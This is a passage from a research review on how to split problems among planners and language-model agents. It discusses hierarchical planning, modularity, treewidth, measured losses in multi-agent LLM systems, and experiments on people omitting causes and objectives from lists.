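A hierarchy of plans has the downward refinement property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can complete every abstract solution without returning to a more abstract level. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this a strong requirement "that is not often met in practice". In *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991), they had already given sufficient conditions for the property that a program can check quickly. These apply to one common type of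 hierarchy, which makes the abstract version by dropping some of the preconditions for actions.

The property guarantees that the outline is safe, but not that it saves any work. To save work, the gaps in the outline also have to be easy to fill and independent of one another. Bacchus and Yang's model shows how much the savings depend on independence. Suppose a plan needs nine steps, with three options at each step. A direct search checks up to 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences. A planner that first finds a three-step outline checks 3³ = 27 sequences, then 27 more for each of the three gaps, for a total of 108. If two of the gaps interact, filling them together takes 3⁶ = 729 sequences, and the total rises to 783. If all three interact, filling them takes 19,683 sequences, as many as the direct search, so the outline saves no work.

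When a planner can't always refine an abstract solution into a detailed one, the amount of extra search depends on how often refinement fails. In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (1992), Bacchus and Yang calculated the expected amount of search for different probabilities that refinement succeeds. Starting from an abstract solution greatly reduced search if this probability was very high or very low, but not necessarily if it was in between. When nearly all abstract solutions fail, they tend to fail early. In the middle range, a planner can fill in several levels of detail before discovering that the abstract solution was wrong.

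A lead agent that writes a set of briefs and never revises the plan relies on downward refinement, a property its problem may or may not have.

### Trees, modules and scattered concerns

In 1964 the architect Christopher Alexander proposed a way to derive the parts of a design from its requirements. The designer lists every requirement and records, for each pair, whether meeting one affects meeting the other. A computer then groups the requirements so that the groups depend on one another as little as possible, and divides each group again in the same way. His worked example was an Indian village with 141 requirements.

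The result is a tree, in which any two groups either share nothing or one contains the other. A year later Alexander argued that living cities do not have this structure. One of his examples was a street corner with a traffic light and a drugstore, where people waiting to cross read the newspapers in the drugstore's rack. The light is part of the traffic system and the rack is part of the shop, but the pavement where people stand is part of both.

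Alexander's *A City is Not a Tree* describes a looser structure than a tree, the semilattice, in which groups can overlap as long as the elements they share also form a group. If {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} are groups, so is {3, 4}. With 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 groups of two or more, whereas a semilattice can contain more than a million. Alexander thought planners prefer trees anyway because a tree is "the easiest vehicle for complex thoughts".

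In *A city is not a semilattice either*, Harary and Rockey (1976) refuted some of Alexander's arguments and his conclusion that cities are semilattices, though they thought this kind of analysis was valuable. Their criticism does not refute the more limited point about trees, because a tree by definition cannot represent something that two separate branches share.

Software engineers can test such ideas more easily than architects, because they can build the same program twice. In 1972 David Parnas compared two designs for a small program that produces an index. The first had a module for each stage, such as reading the text, sorting it and printing it. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the other modules, such as how the program stores lines of text. Both designs would work, but changing the storage format would affect every module in the first design and only one in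 the second. Parnas advised designers to begin with the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each its own module.

Some requirements cannot be confined to one module. In 1997, Gregor Kiczales and colleagues described an image-processing program. A clear version, with a separate component for each operation, took 768 lines, but an efficient version took 35,213 because the programmers had to merge steps from many components to save time and memory. The researchers said that efficiency "cross-cut" the components, and the term "cross-cutting concern" comes from this line of work. They proposed writing each such concern once, in its own place, and having a program called a weaver insert it wherever it applies.

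Peri Tarr and colleagues generalised the point in 1999, under the name "tyranny of the dominant decomposition". Any single way of dividing a program into modules scatters some related code across several of them. For example, a program that can calculate, print and check numbers, sums and products needs nine pieces of code, one for each combination of task and expression type. Making a module for each type spreads the printing code across three modules, while making one for each task does the same to the code for sums.

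Tarr and colleagues argued from examples like this and did not measure how often scattering causes harm. The grid applies well beyond software. A report on hotter summers with a chapter for each city department will scatter the needs of elderly people across the chapters, while organizing it by groups of residents will scatter the budget instead.

### Treewidth: how much has to cross a cut

A problem can sometimes be split even when one concern affects every part. If an engineer held the air in the duct at 18 degrees, anyone who knew that figure could predict each room's temperature almost separately. Similarly, Simon described how architects settle general matters early, such as the style of a house. These decisions then constrain every component they affect.

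Treewidth measures how well a problem suits this strategy. The problem's constraint graph has a dot for each choice and a line between any two choices that appear in the same constraint. The solver arranges the choices into overlapping groups and joins the groups into a tree. All the choices in a constraint must appear together in at least one group, and the groups that contain any given choice must form a connected part of the tree. Cutting the tree between two neighbouring groups then splits the problem into two sides that are linked only by the choices those groups share. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement can achieve. If the treewidth is low, the solver can split the problem so that the two sides of each cut share only a few choices.

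For example, suppose there are ten yes-or-no choices in a row, and each constrains only the next. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but a solver can move along the row and check the four combinations of each neighbouring pair, 36 in all. The groups are pairs, so the treewidth is 1. Adding an eleventh yes-or-no choice that constrains all the others, as the duct does, raises the treewidth only to 2. The solver can work along the row once assuming "yes" for the eleventh choice and once assuming "no", which takes 72 checks instead of 2,048. If each of the original ten choices constrained every other, a single group would have to hold them all, so the treewidth would be 9 and splitting would save nothing.

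This is more encouraging than the building's matrix, where no regrouping could remove the links between groups. Those links remain, but the solver can handle them if few choices cross each cut and the workers pass on the right information.

Each side usually has to report the best it can do for every combination of the shared choices, rather than make a single recommendation. In the flooded town, each team would send the council a list of what it could achieve with different amounts of money, instead of its favourite option. With three shared yes-or-no choices, a report needs eight entries, and with 20 it needs more than a million.

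In *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use formal measures of complexity to decide how to split tasks for language models.

### Where the list of interactions comes from

When a problem's structure is known, these theories can show whether a proposed split is safe and often what its drawbacks will be. But the answer depends on an accurate description of that structure. In Chapman's planner, TWEAK, each action has a list of the conditions it makes true or false. TWEAK treats everything else as unchanged, so the proof that it works covers only the listed effects. If someone leaves out a side effect, TWEAK can produce a plan that is correct according to the lists but fails when carried out.

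Chapman wrote that this format is too restrictive to represent most domains. His theorems suggest that no efficient general-purpose planner could work with a much richer one.

In a messy problem, nobody starts with a list of which requirements interact, and making one may be most of the work. Alexander's village had 141 requirements, so he had to consider 9,870 pairs. Even a complete set of pairs would miss three-way conflicts like the one over the flooded town's budget. According to Dorst, a design researcher, most methods that focus on the design process seem to make strong assumptions about design problems, including that subproblems are independent. Simon relied on the architect's training to divide the problem in a way that respects the main interactions, which helps only in fields where people have already designed many similar things.

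A language model might write the description instead. Wray and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Karthik Valmeekam and others, in which a model translated blocks-world problems into a formal language and a conventional planner solved them. The combination did much better than the model alone. However, a person had told the model the possible actions and what each one did, so the model did not have to discover how the blocks interfere with one another.

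Some interactions between parts appear only after the work has begun. Simon noticed that architects find some of the relevant information late, after a long search, and some of that almost by accident. A planner who has kept a constraint graph can add the new interaction and see which finished parts it affects. With only a list of subquestions, the planner would have to recheck every part.

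## Formal models of dividing work among language models

Planning theorists start from a list of how a problem's parts affect one another, while researchers who model teams of language models usually start from the messages between workers and ask how much information they lose.

### Subproblems with short answers

One proposal from online discussions of factored cognition is that a good subproblem has a short solution, where the solution includes everything about the subproblem that matters for solving the whole problem. A chess player who has spent an hour looking for her best move will have learned too much about the possible moves to fit into a brief message. But if she asks a helper whether one bishop move is any good, the helper might need only three words to tell her that it is terrible. She can use that answer without following the analysis behind it. Low treewidth helps for a similar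 reason, since a report can be short if few choices cross the cut.

A critic of the proposal offered a counterexample in which the problem is to work out two long strings of ones and zeros and then combine them with XOR, an operation that writes 1 wherever the strings differ and 0 wherever they match. The natural split gives each of two workers one string, and it seems a good split because their answers, though long, are easy to combine. The proposal's author replied that the final answer is just as long as each string, and that the criterion favours a different split, in which one worker produces the first half of the final answer and the other the second half, so that each report is half as long.

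That may not be an improvement. If nobody can work out half of a string without working out all of it, each worker has to work out the whole string, and the total work doubles. The critic suggested comparing decompositions by the total work they require, including writing the instructions and any repeated work. This seems the better measure, and the length of the answers would be one part of it.

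The difficulty with a messy problem is knowing what matters for the whole. The housing team in the flooded town can report "relocate, 10 million pounds", which is short and accurate but omits that another 6 million would let the residents stay. In a meeting, someone from the team could mention this on hearing that another team had money to spare, but a worker who has sent in a report and left has no chance to do so.

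### Three sources of loss

A bad result might come from splitting the task, from the workers, or from combining their answers. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates these three sources of error for tasks that require reading a long text. In the paper's system, a planner model writes the instructions, each worker reads one chunk, and a manager model combines the workers' reports.

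The method compares four scores, shown here with invented numbers.

| What produces the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The correct answer itself | 1.00 |
| Best possible reports, best possible manager | 0.80 |
| Best possible reports, actual manager | 0.72 |
| Actual reports, actual manager | 0.54 |

Going down the table, the score keeps 80, 90 and then 75 per cent of its previous value, which leaves 54 per cent of the original score (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54). Xu and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each ratio, which turns the product into a sum. The task loss of 0.22, aggregation loss of 0.11 and model loss of 0.29 add up to a total loss of 0.62.

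Task loss is the loss that remains when every worker sends the best report the format allows and the manager makes the best possible use of the reports. In the example, perfect workers would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.72, and a perfect manager would then raise it to 0.80. Only a different split or a different report format could raise it further. Xu and colleagues call this the "silo effect".

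Sometimes a small change in what the workers report is enough to preserve the information the manager needs. One task is to find the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker has the numbers 3, 8 and 9, and another has 4, 5 and 7. If each reports the second smallest number in its own list, the manager receives 8 and 5 and cannot recover the right answer, which is 4. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 3, 8, 4 and 5 and can easily find the answer. The planner model wrote instructions of the second kind without human help.

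The researchers tested models on six tasks, using texts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives results for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the longest texts. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the tasks use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Whole text at once | 1,000-token chunks | Best chunk size tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
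| Find a number by its rank | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Name a hidden character | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped with five of the six tasks, at least with a well-chosen chunk size. On the number task, the split Llama system beat GPT-4o, a stronger model, which scored 0.33 when it read the whole list. The exception was a task in which the model reads a script with one character's name hidden and has to identify that character. The clues are in how the characters talk to one another across the whole script, and accuracy fell as the chunks got smaller. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference.

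The result for hidden characters is consistent with high task loss but doesn't measure it. Measuring task loss would require the best possible reports, and nobody knows what those would contain. Xu and colleagues instead used the gap between performance with and without splitting. They also compared simple instructions with the planner's more careful ones and counted the improvement as lower aggregation loss, but by their definitions, changing what the workers report can lower task loss too. The main models in these tests date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the breakdown of losses applies to any model.

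Xu and colleagues also proved that splitting must outperform a single model on long enough texts if the single model's loss grows faster than the length of the text and the split system's loss grows at most in proportion to it. A messy problem may not meet the second condition, because doubling the number of parts can more than quadruple the number of links that a split might cut. For example, ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and twenty parts in 190.

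### Can a team beat a single agent?

Other researchers have published seemingly contradictory proofs about whether a team of agents can, in general, do better than one. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) argue that much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base the case for a single agent on the data processing inequality, a theorem showing that processing information cannot increase what it reveals about something else. A summary of a witness statement may be easier to read than the statement, but it can't contain evidence about the culprit that the statement lacks. A detective with the full statement could write the same summary and draw the same conclusion from it, so having the full statement is never a disadvantage if the detective makes perfect use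 of it. Likewise, an agent with the full context could write any message that a teammate would have received, and then do whatever the teammate would have done.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved a similar result for any network of agents in which messages never travel in a circle. They compared the network with an ideal decision maker who sees everything that enters the network from outside, including the results of each agent's searches. If four subagents read forty sources between them, the ideal decision maker has read all forty. The theorem shows that dividing up the evidence and passing on summaries cannot improve on the best decision made with all the same evidence in one place. It does not show that one agent should do all the searching, because the comparison takes the search results as given.

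Ao and colleagues also calculated how much information a message loses, which depends on how far the recipient's beliefs are from those the full information would support. Suppose the housing team's files show that residents on half the streets have a 90 per cent chance of accepting relocation and those on the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The team's summary gives only the average, 50 per cent, which is accurate but doesn't let the council tell the two groups of streets apart. Under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast, the loss is (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.32 per street.

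Ao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. It answered 90.7 per cent correctly by itself, 41.2 per cent when the work passed through two agents, and 22.5 per cent with five agents, which is no better than guessing. With three agents, accuracy was 43.5 per cent in the ordinary relay and 75.2 per cent in a version that used probabilities for the answers. These results show that a relay can destroy information and that the format of the messages matters. They are not typical of useful delegation, because a team gains nothing by splitting a short question.

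Another of their experiments is closer to a council's problem. Specialists each read one record about a service and sent a short report to a planner, who had to assign limited resources to several tasks. The planner and a reviewer who saw the same reports each got five of eight assignments right, while a reviewer who could go back to the full records got all eight right. The planner and the first reviewer had already made the best decisions the reports allowed. More careful thinking would not have helped them, because a reviewer cannot recover a fact that no report contains. This mechanism is clear, although the experiment covered only eight cases.

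These proofs show what is possible for an agent that uses its information perfectly, which real models do not do. Tran and Kiela therefore also tested the claim on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. With limits of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average accuracy across the models and question sets, though often by a small margin.

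At the largest limit, 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6 per cent correct. Three kinds of team in which several agents worked on the full question, such as two agents debating each other, averaged between 42.0 and 42.3 per cent, so adding agents barely lowered accuracy on these questions. The two kinds that split the question into steps or subtasks averaged 38.7 and 39.9 per cent, about three or four points below the single agent.

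Tran and Kiela then damaged the text that the agents received. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 per cent the team that worked in steps was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. These results fit their theory, which allows a team to do better when a single agent has enough trouble using its context, but here that happened only when the damage was severe.

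Tang and colleagues published the opposing proof in 2025. As Anchan and Sen describe it, several agents answer every step of a task independently, and a selector usually picks a correct answer if at least one agent has found it. Suppose each agent gets a step right 90 per cent of the time, three agents attempt each step, and the selector picks a correct answer 98 per cent of the time when there is one. The team then gets each step right with probability 0.98 × (1 − 0.1³), or about 97.9 per cent. Over 10 steps, the team succeeds 81 per cent of the time and a single agent 35 per cent. Over 50 steps, the team succeeds 35 per cent of the time and a single agent 0.5 per cent. The ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's grows without limit as the task gets longer.

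This argument depends on the agents' errors being independent, and it gives the team three times as many attempts without penalty. If all three agents share a false assumption, they all fail, and the selector has no correct answer to choose. The model also leaves out losses from handoffs and any decline in the single agent's performance as its context fills up. Anchan and Sen conclude that Tang and colleagues' theorem is about repetition and has little bearing on decomposition. That seems right, since every agent in the model has all the information.

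### When a fresh start is worth a handoff

Anchan and Sen's model includes a drawback of keeping the work together and a drawback of dividing it. An agent that does everything has to work with an ever longer context, which makes each step less reliable. Handing the work to a new agent resets the context, but the summary that agent receives may leave something out.

In one example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. A fresh agent also receives a 300-token summary. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success, so losses at successive steps add up. For small values, the loss is close to the chance of failure. The loss at each step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context, with both numbers invented for the example.

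At step *t*, the single agent's context is 1,000 + 400*t* tokens, so its loss is 0.007 + 0.002*t*, which rises from 0.009 at the first step to 0.107 at the fiftieth. If a new agent takes over for every transaction, each agent after the first has a context of 1,000 + 300 + 400 = 1,700 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.0105. The handoff adds 0.02, for a total of 0.0305 per step.

The single agent's loss on an individual step first exceeds 0.0305 at step 12, but by then the team has incurred losses from eleven handoffs and needs more steps to make up for them. Over *L* steps, the single agent's total loss minus the team's is (*L* − 1)(0.001*L* − 0.0215). This is positive when *L* is greater than 21.5, so the team has the lower total loss from 22 steps onwards.

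| Steps | Single agent's total loss | Team's total loss | Single agent succeeds | Team succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.284 | 84% | 75% |
| 21 | 0.609 | 0.619 | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| 22 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| 50 | 2.900 | 1.504 | 6% | 22% |

In this example, the ideal is between four and five steps per agent, because longer turns mean fewer handoffs. Giving each agent five steps instead of one raises the team's chance of completing 50 steps from 22 to 41 per cent.

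If extra context did no harm, handoffs could only hurt performance, and a single agent would always do at least as well as a team. Tran and Kiela, and Ao and colleagues, reach the same conclusion, also by assuming perfect use of context. By contrast, a team can keep working almost indefinitely if its handoffs lose no information. The system MAKER, for example, completed a million-step puzzle by passing on the puzzle's complete state.

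### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then tested the formal model on real runs with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The ledgers had a running balance and six kinds of transaction, two of which depended on earlier entries. A "release" returned an amount that had been put on hold, and a "reversal" undid a deposit or withdrawal. Both referred to an entry 3 to 12 steps back by its code, without giving the amount. A new agent took over every five transactions, so the amount it needed was often in a part of the ledger it had never seen.

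Each outgoing agent wrote a note listing the balance, every open hold, and the codes and amounts of the last twelve transactions.

The researchers first measured the single agent's failure rate per step at different context lengths. It rose from 2.7 per cent below 2,000 tokens to 71 per cent above 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, they ran the same five transactions twice, once continuing in the old conversation and once starting from a note, and corrected for the difference in context length. From these measurements they calculated that the team should start to outperform the single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. They then compared their predictions with results for 100 ledgers at each of three depths.

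| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team did better than the single agent at every depth, and no prediction was off by more than 9 percentage points. The team also reached the correct final balance more often, in 64, 18 and 10 per cent of ledgers, compared with 49, 4 and 0 per cent for the single agent.

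This is good evidence that context length can outweigh handoff loss on such a task, but it doesn't confirm the crossover. The researchers tested no depth below 20, and their uncertainty range for the crossover was 6 to 27. They estimated the total loss per handoff at 0.036, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could be zero or five times the estimate. They also settled the details of the calculation only after all the runs were complete, although the team's results did not enter into the predictions.

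The percentages in the table exclude one kind of transaction, fees calculated as a percentage of the current balance. An agent that receives a wrong balance will usually get the fee wrong, even if its arithmetic is perfect. In the later part of the team's ledgers, 283 of the 340 fees that followed a wrong balance were wrong, compared with 3 of the 55 that followed a correct one. Anchan and Sen excluded fees because wrong fees mostly reflect earlier errors. That is reasonable for measuring the reliability of a step, but the balance is the ledger's closest equivalent to a shared budget, and errors in it spread through the excluded fees.

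An earlier experiment with the same model showed that a single agent can also lose a requirement that applies to the whole task. Anchan and Sen told the model to end its reply with the answer on a line in a particular format, then placed up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between that instruction and an arithmetic problem. Arithmetic errors rose only from 5.5 per cent of replies with no extra text to 6 per cent with the most, but the share of replies without the required line rose from zero to 25.5 per cent. Splitting the work might help here, because a planner could repeat the instruction in every brief, but the planner would first have to recognise that the instruction applied to every part.

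### Why an average can mislead

The note in the ledger test covered the last twelve transactions, and no release or reversal referred back further than that. The designers knew every dependency and made sure the note had room for it. In a messy problem, someone has to decide what to put in the note before anyone knows which facts a later worker will need. Handoff loss measured on ledgers therefore shows how well a model passes on information it was told to include, but not whether it would have thought to include it.

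Anchan and Sen's model also uses the same handoff loss at every boundary and for every task. Suppose a council's advisers have 100 problems, ten of which contain a concern that affects several parts. A team always loses that concern, so it fails on those ten but solves the other 90. A single agent solves 85 per cent of either kind. The team solves more problems overall, 90 against 85, but the single agent solves eight or nine of the ten with a cross-cutting concern, while the team solves none.

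The same average can also give the wrong forecast for longer tasks. If each handoff independently had a 10 per cent chance of ruining the work, the chance of success after ten handoffs would be 35 per cent. If the failures always came from the same ten problems in every hundred, 90 per cent of the work would still succeed. The ledger results may reflect such clustering, since the single agent did slightly better than predicted at two of the three depths. Anchan and Sen suggest that its failures were concentrated in the harder ledgers.

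Ao and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it weights a lost fact by how much that fact would change beliefs about the right answer, so one missing sentence can count for more than a page of missing detail. But someone has to define the right answer first, and no measure of this kind can show that they asked the wrong question. If the flooded town's council asks only for the cheapest scheme, a summary that omits the residents' wish to stay loses nothing by this measure.

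The formal models also take the decomposition as given. Xu and colleagues cut texts by length, and a ledger is already a list of transactions. But the choice of parts can determine how well a model performs. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that an expert's way of splitting one long task greatly improved GPT-5's score, while automated methods improved it little.

Researchers could still make the handoff loss more informative by measuring it separately for work that depends on other parts. They could do this in the ledger task, where a deposit entry includes its own amount but a release or reversal depends on an amount from an earlier entry. If notes caused more failures on releases and reversals than on deposits, the difference would show how much the team loses on long-range dependencies. An average over all transactions can hide this loss.

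## Tests of what people and models leave out when they list a problem's parts

The formal models start from an existing list of a problem's parts. In the 1970s, psychologists used a problem familiar to most drivers to test whether people notice when such a list is incomplete.

### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. The failure is at the top, and each branch below it is a type of cause. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of systems such as nuclear reactors. If they leave out a branch, the estimate may be too low, so it matters whether a reader would notice the omission.

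Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), gave college students a tree of reasons why a car fails to start, with six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". They asked the students to think of 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions warned that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

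One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the main branches removed. Students who allowed for the missing causes would have added those causes' share to "all other problems". The table shows the average estimates, which the same researchers reported again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
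|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 delays in the full tree, so "all other problems" should have risen by 39. It rose by only 6.2, or about 16 per cent of that. In the second pruned tree, it rose by about 28 per cent of what it should have. The students assigned most of the missing delays to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 delays, although the students had learned nothing new about batteries.

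A second experiment gave the same result. People who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving out part of a problem can therefore make the whole problem seem less likely, as well as hiding that part.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. The second group put "all other problems" at 21.5 delays, when it should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics' estimate for "all other problems" rose by about 41 per cent of the amount it should have, compared with 16 per cent for students with the same tree. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

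Adding detail to the branches made little difference to people's estimates, but they attributed about 30 per cent more failures to the same set of problems when they saw it as two branches instead of one. This suggests how a planner divides a problem can affect how much weight each part receives. If the flooded town's planner listed "walls" and "upstream storage" separately but kept housing as one item, readers might give flood defences more weight just because of the split.

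Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the insensitivity to missing branches. The first was availability, that people judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily, and causes missing from the page come to mind less easily. The second was ambiguity, that someone who thinks of a loose wire may count it under a branch that is still there instead of under "all other problems". The third was credibility, that people might reasonably assume whoever drew the tree had included everything important.

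The researchers varied the story participants heard about the tree to make it seem more or less credible. In separate tasks, they had people generate causes and sort them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect. Telling readers that a list is only a rough draft might correct misplaced trust, but it doesn't bring the missing causes to mind. That may be why the warning in the original instructions did so little.

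### Objectives people forget to list

The participants in those experiments judged a list that someone else had made. Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to make their own lists of what they wanted from an important decision, a subject they should know better than anyone else.

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies with business students. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. They then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30 and marked which of these matched something they had already written. Ticked objectives without a match counted as missed.

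| | Business school, first study | Business school, second study | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants included in the results | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Average number ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the participant's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

On average, participants missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. In the first study, 71 per cent missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10 per cent missed the most important one. In the second study, participants ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This time, 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five, and 35 per cent had missed the most important one.

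The internship study tested whether more time would help. The students were choosing internships and had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed about half of them. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

One objection is that people given a long list tend to tick items they don't really care about. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and had no reason to rate such items highly. They also added an unlikely objective, mentoring other employees, at the rating stage, and it received an average rating of only 2.9. But this objective was never on the master list, so its low rating does not show how many irrelevant items people would tick. Participants left about half of each master list unticked, which is more reassuring.

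However, participants could be generous about what counted as a match. One student matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" with opportunities to interact with senior managers. If such matches were common, participants missed more than the table shows.

The studies do not show that incomplete lists led to worse decisions. A student who forgets to write down "near my family" still wants to be near them, and will probably hesitate over an internship on the other side of the country. The same omission is more serious in decomposition, because a worker who receives a written brief doesn't know the student's unstated wishes.

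### Twelve executives

Bond and colleagues also describe a real case from 1995, when Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquired firms, decide what it was trying to achieve. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking about customers, shareholders, employees, society and other groups. He then sent each executive a written list of their objectives to correct and extend.

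The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and individual totals ranged from 8 to 23. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed as a group that it represented what the company wanted, so the 36 per cent figure is not quite comparable with those for students who ticked items one by one. An objective that none of the 12 had thought of would also be missing from the list used to judge them.

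Combining several people's lists helps much more with some objectives than with others. Nine of the 12 executives mentioned building integrated software, so any panel of five executives would have included at least two who did. Only one mentioned being a good corporate citizen, the only objective in the category for society. A randomly chosen panel of five would have included that executive about 42 per cent of the time. A larger panel would be more likely to include someone who mentions a rare concern, but a council that consults five officials about the flooded town can still easily miss a concern that only a sixth official would have mentioned.

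### What helps people to list more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney studied why people omit objectives and how to reduce these omissions. They had students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a fuller list and asked why they had missed some. In 49 per cent of the 78 usable answers, students described thinking too narrowly, such as getting stuck on a few aspects of the choice. In another 36 per cent, they described not thinking hard enough.

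The researchers also divided the master lists from their earlier studies into four categories each and found that participants' own objectives clustered in some categories. In one study, participants listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, when an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. This evidence for narrow thinking is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ranked each person's categories by how many objectives that person had listed in them. The top category would usually have exceeded the average even if the objectives had come to mind at random.

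Their experiments with different instructions are more useful. In one, 158 business students listed their objectives for choosing a school. Some received a blank page, some a page divided into categories such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs", and some a page that began with four examples. Students with categories listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those with a blank page. But when they went through the master list, both groups found that they had missed an average of 7.9 relevant objectives. The extra objectives that students listed under the categories were apparently more specific versions of the same ideas.

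The students who saw examples did worst, missing 10.8. Psychologists already knew that seeing part of a list can make it harder to recall the rest. The four examples themselves could also account for some of the difference, if students did not count them as their own.

In another experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives and then had a chance to add more. Before adding to their lists, most groups read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and that most can add more if they think further.

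| Request | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| People usually miss half; add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| The same, but add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same, but add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same, but add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| The same as the second request, with four categories | 3.56 | 81% |

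Asking students whether anything was missing had little effect. Telling them that something almost certainly was missing had a much larger effect, and the objectives they added were about as important to them as those they had started with (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9). These results do not show that the approach would work for a planner using a language model. The students were searching their own wishes and usually added well under nine objectives, whereas a model can easily produce nine more items whether or not nine are missing.

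### A hundred model-made analyses of a supply chain

Researchers have also compared language models' lists with lists made by people. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to automate part of Frederic Vester's sensitivity model, a method for studying problems in which many factors affect one another.

The system identifies at least five stakeholders. A separate agent for each one suggests three to five factors, and another agent merges duplicates. For every ordered pair of factors, the model then scores from 0 to 3 how strongly the first affects the second, and marks whether the first raises or lowers the second. With 20 factors, there are 380 pairs to judge.

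The scores determine each factor's role. A factor's active sum is the total of its effects on the others, and its passive sum is the total of their effects on it. If only the active sum is above average, the factor is active, which makes it a possible lever. If only the passive sum is above average, it is reactive and may serve as an indicator. A factor is critical if both are above average and buffering if neither is.

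Pehlke and Jansen ran the system 100 times on the transport of clothing from Shanghai to the Nordic countries. They compared the results with the 26 factors in a 2012 study of the same subject by the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute. A separate program counted a factor from the study as found if its name was similar enough in meaning to the name of a factor in the model's list.

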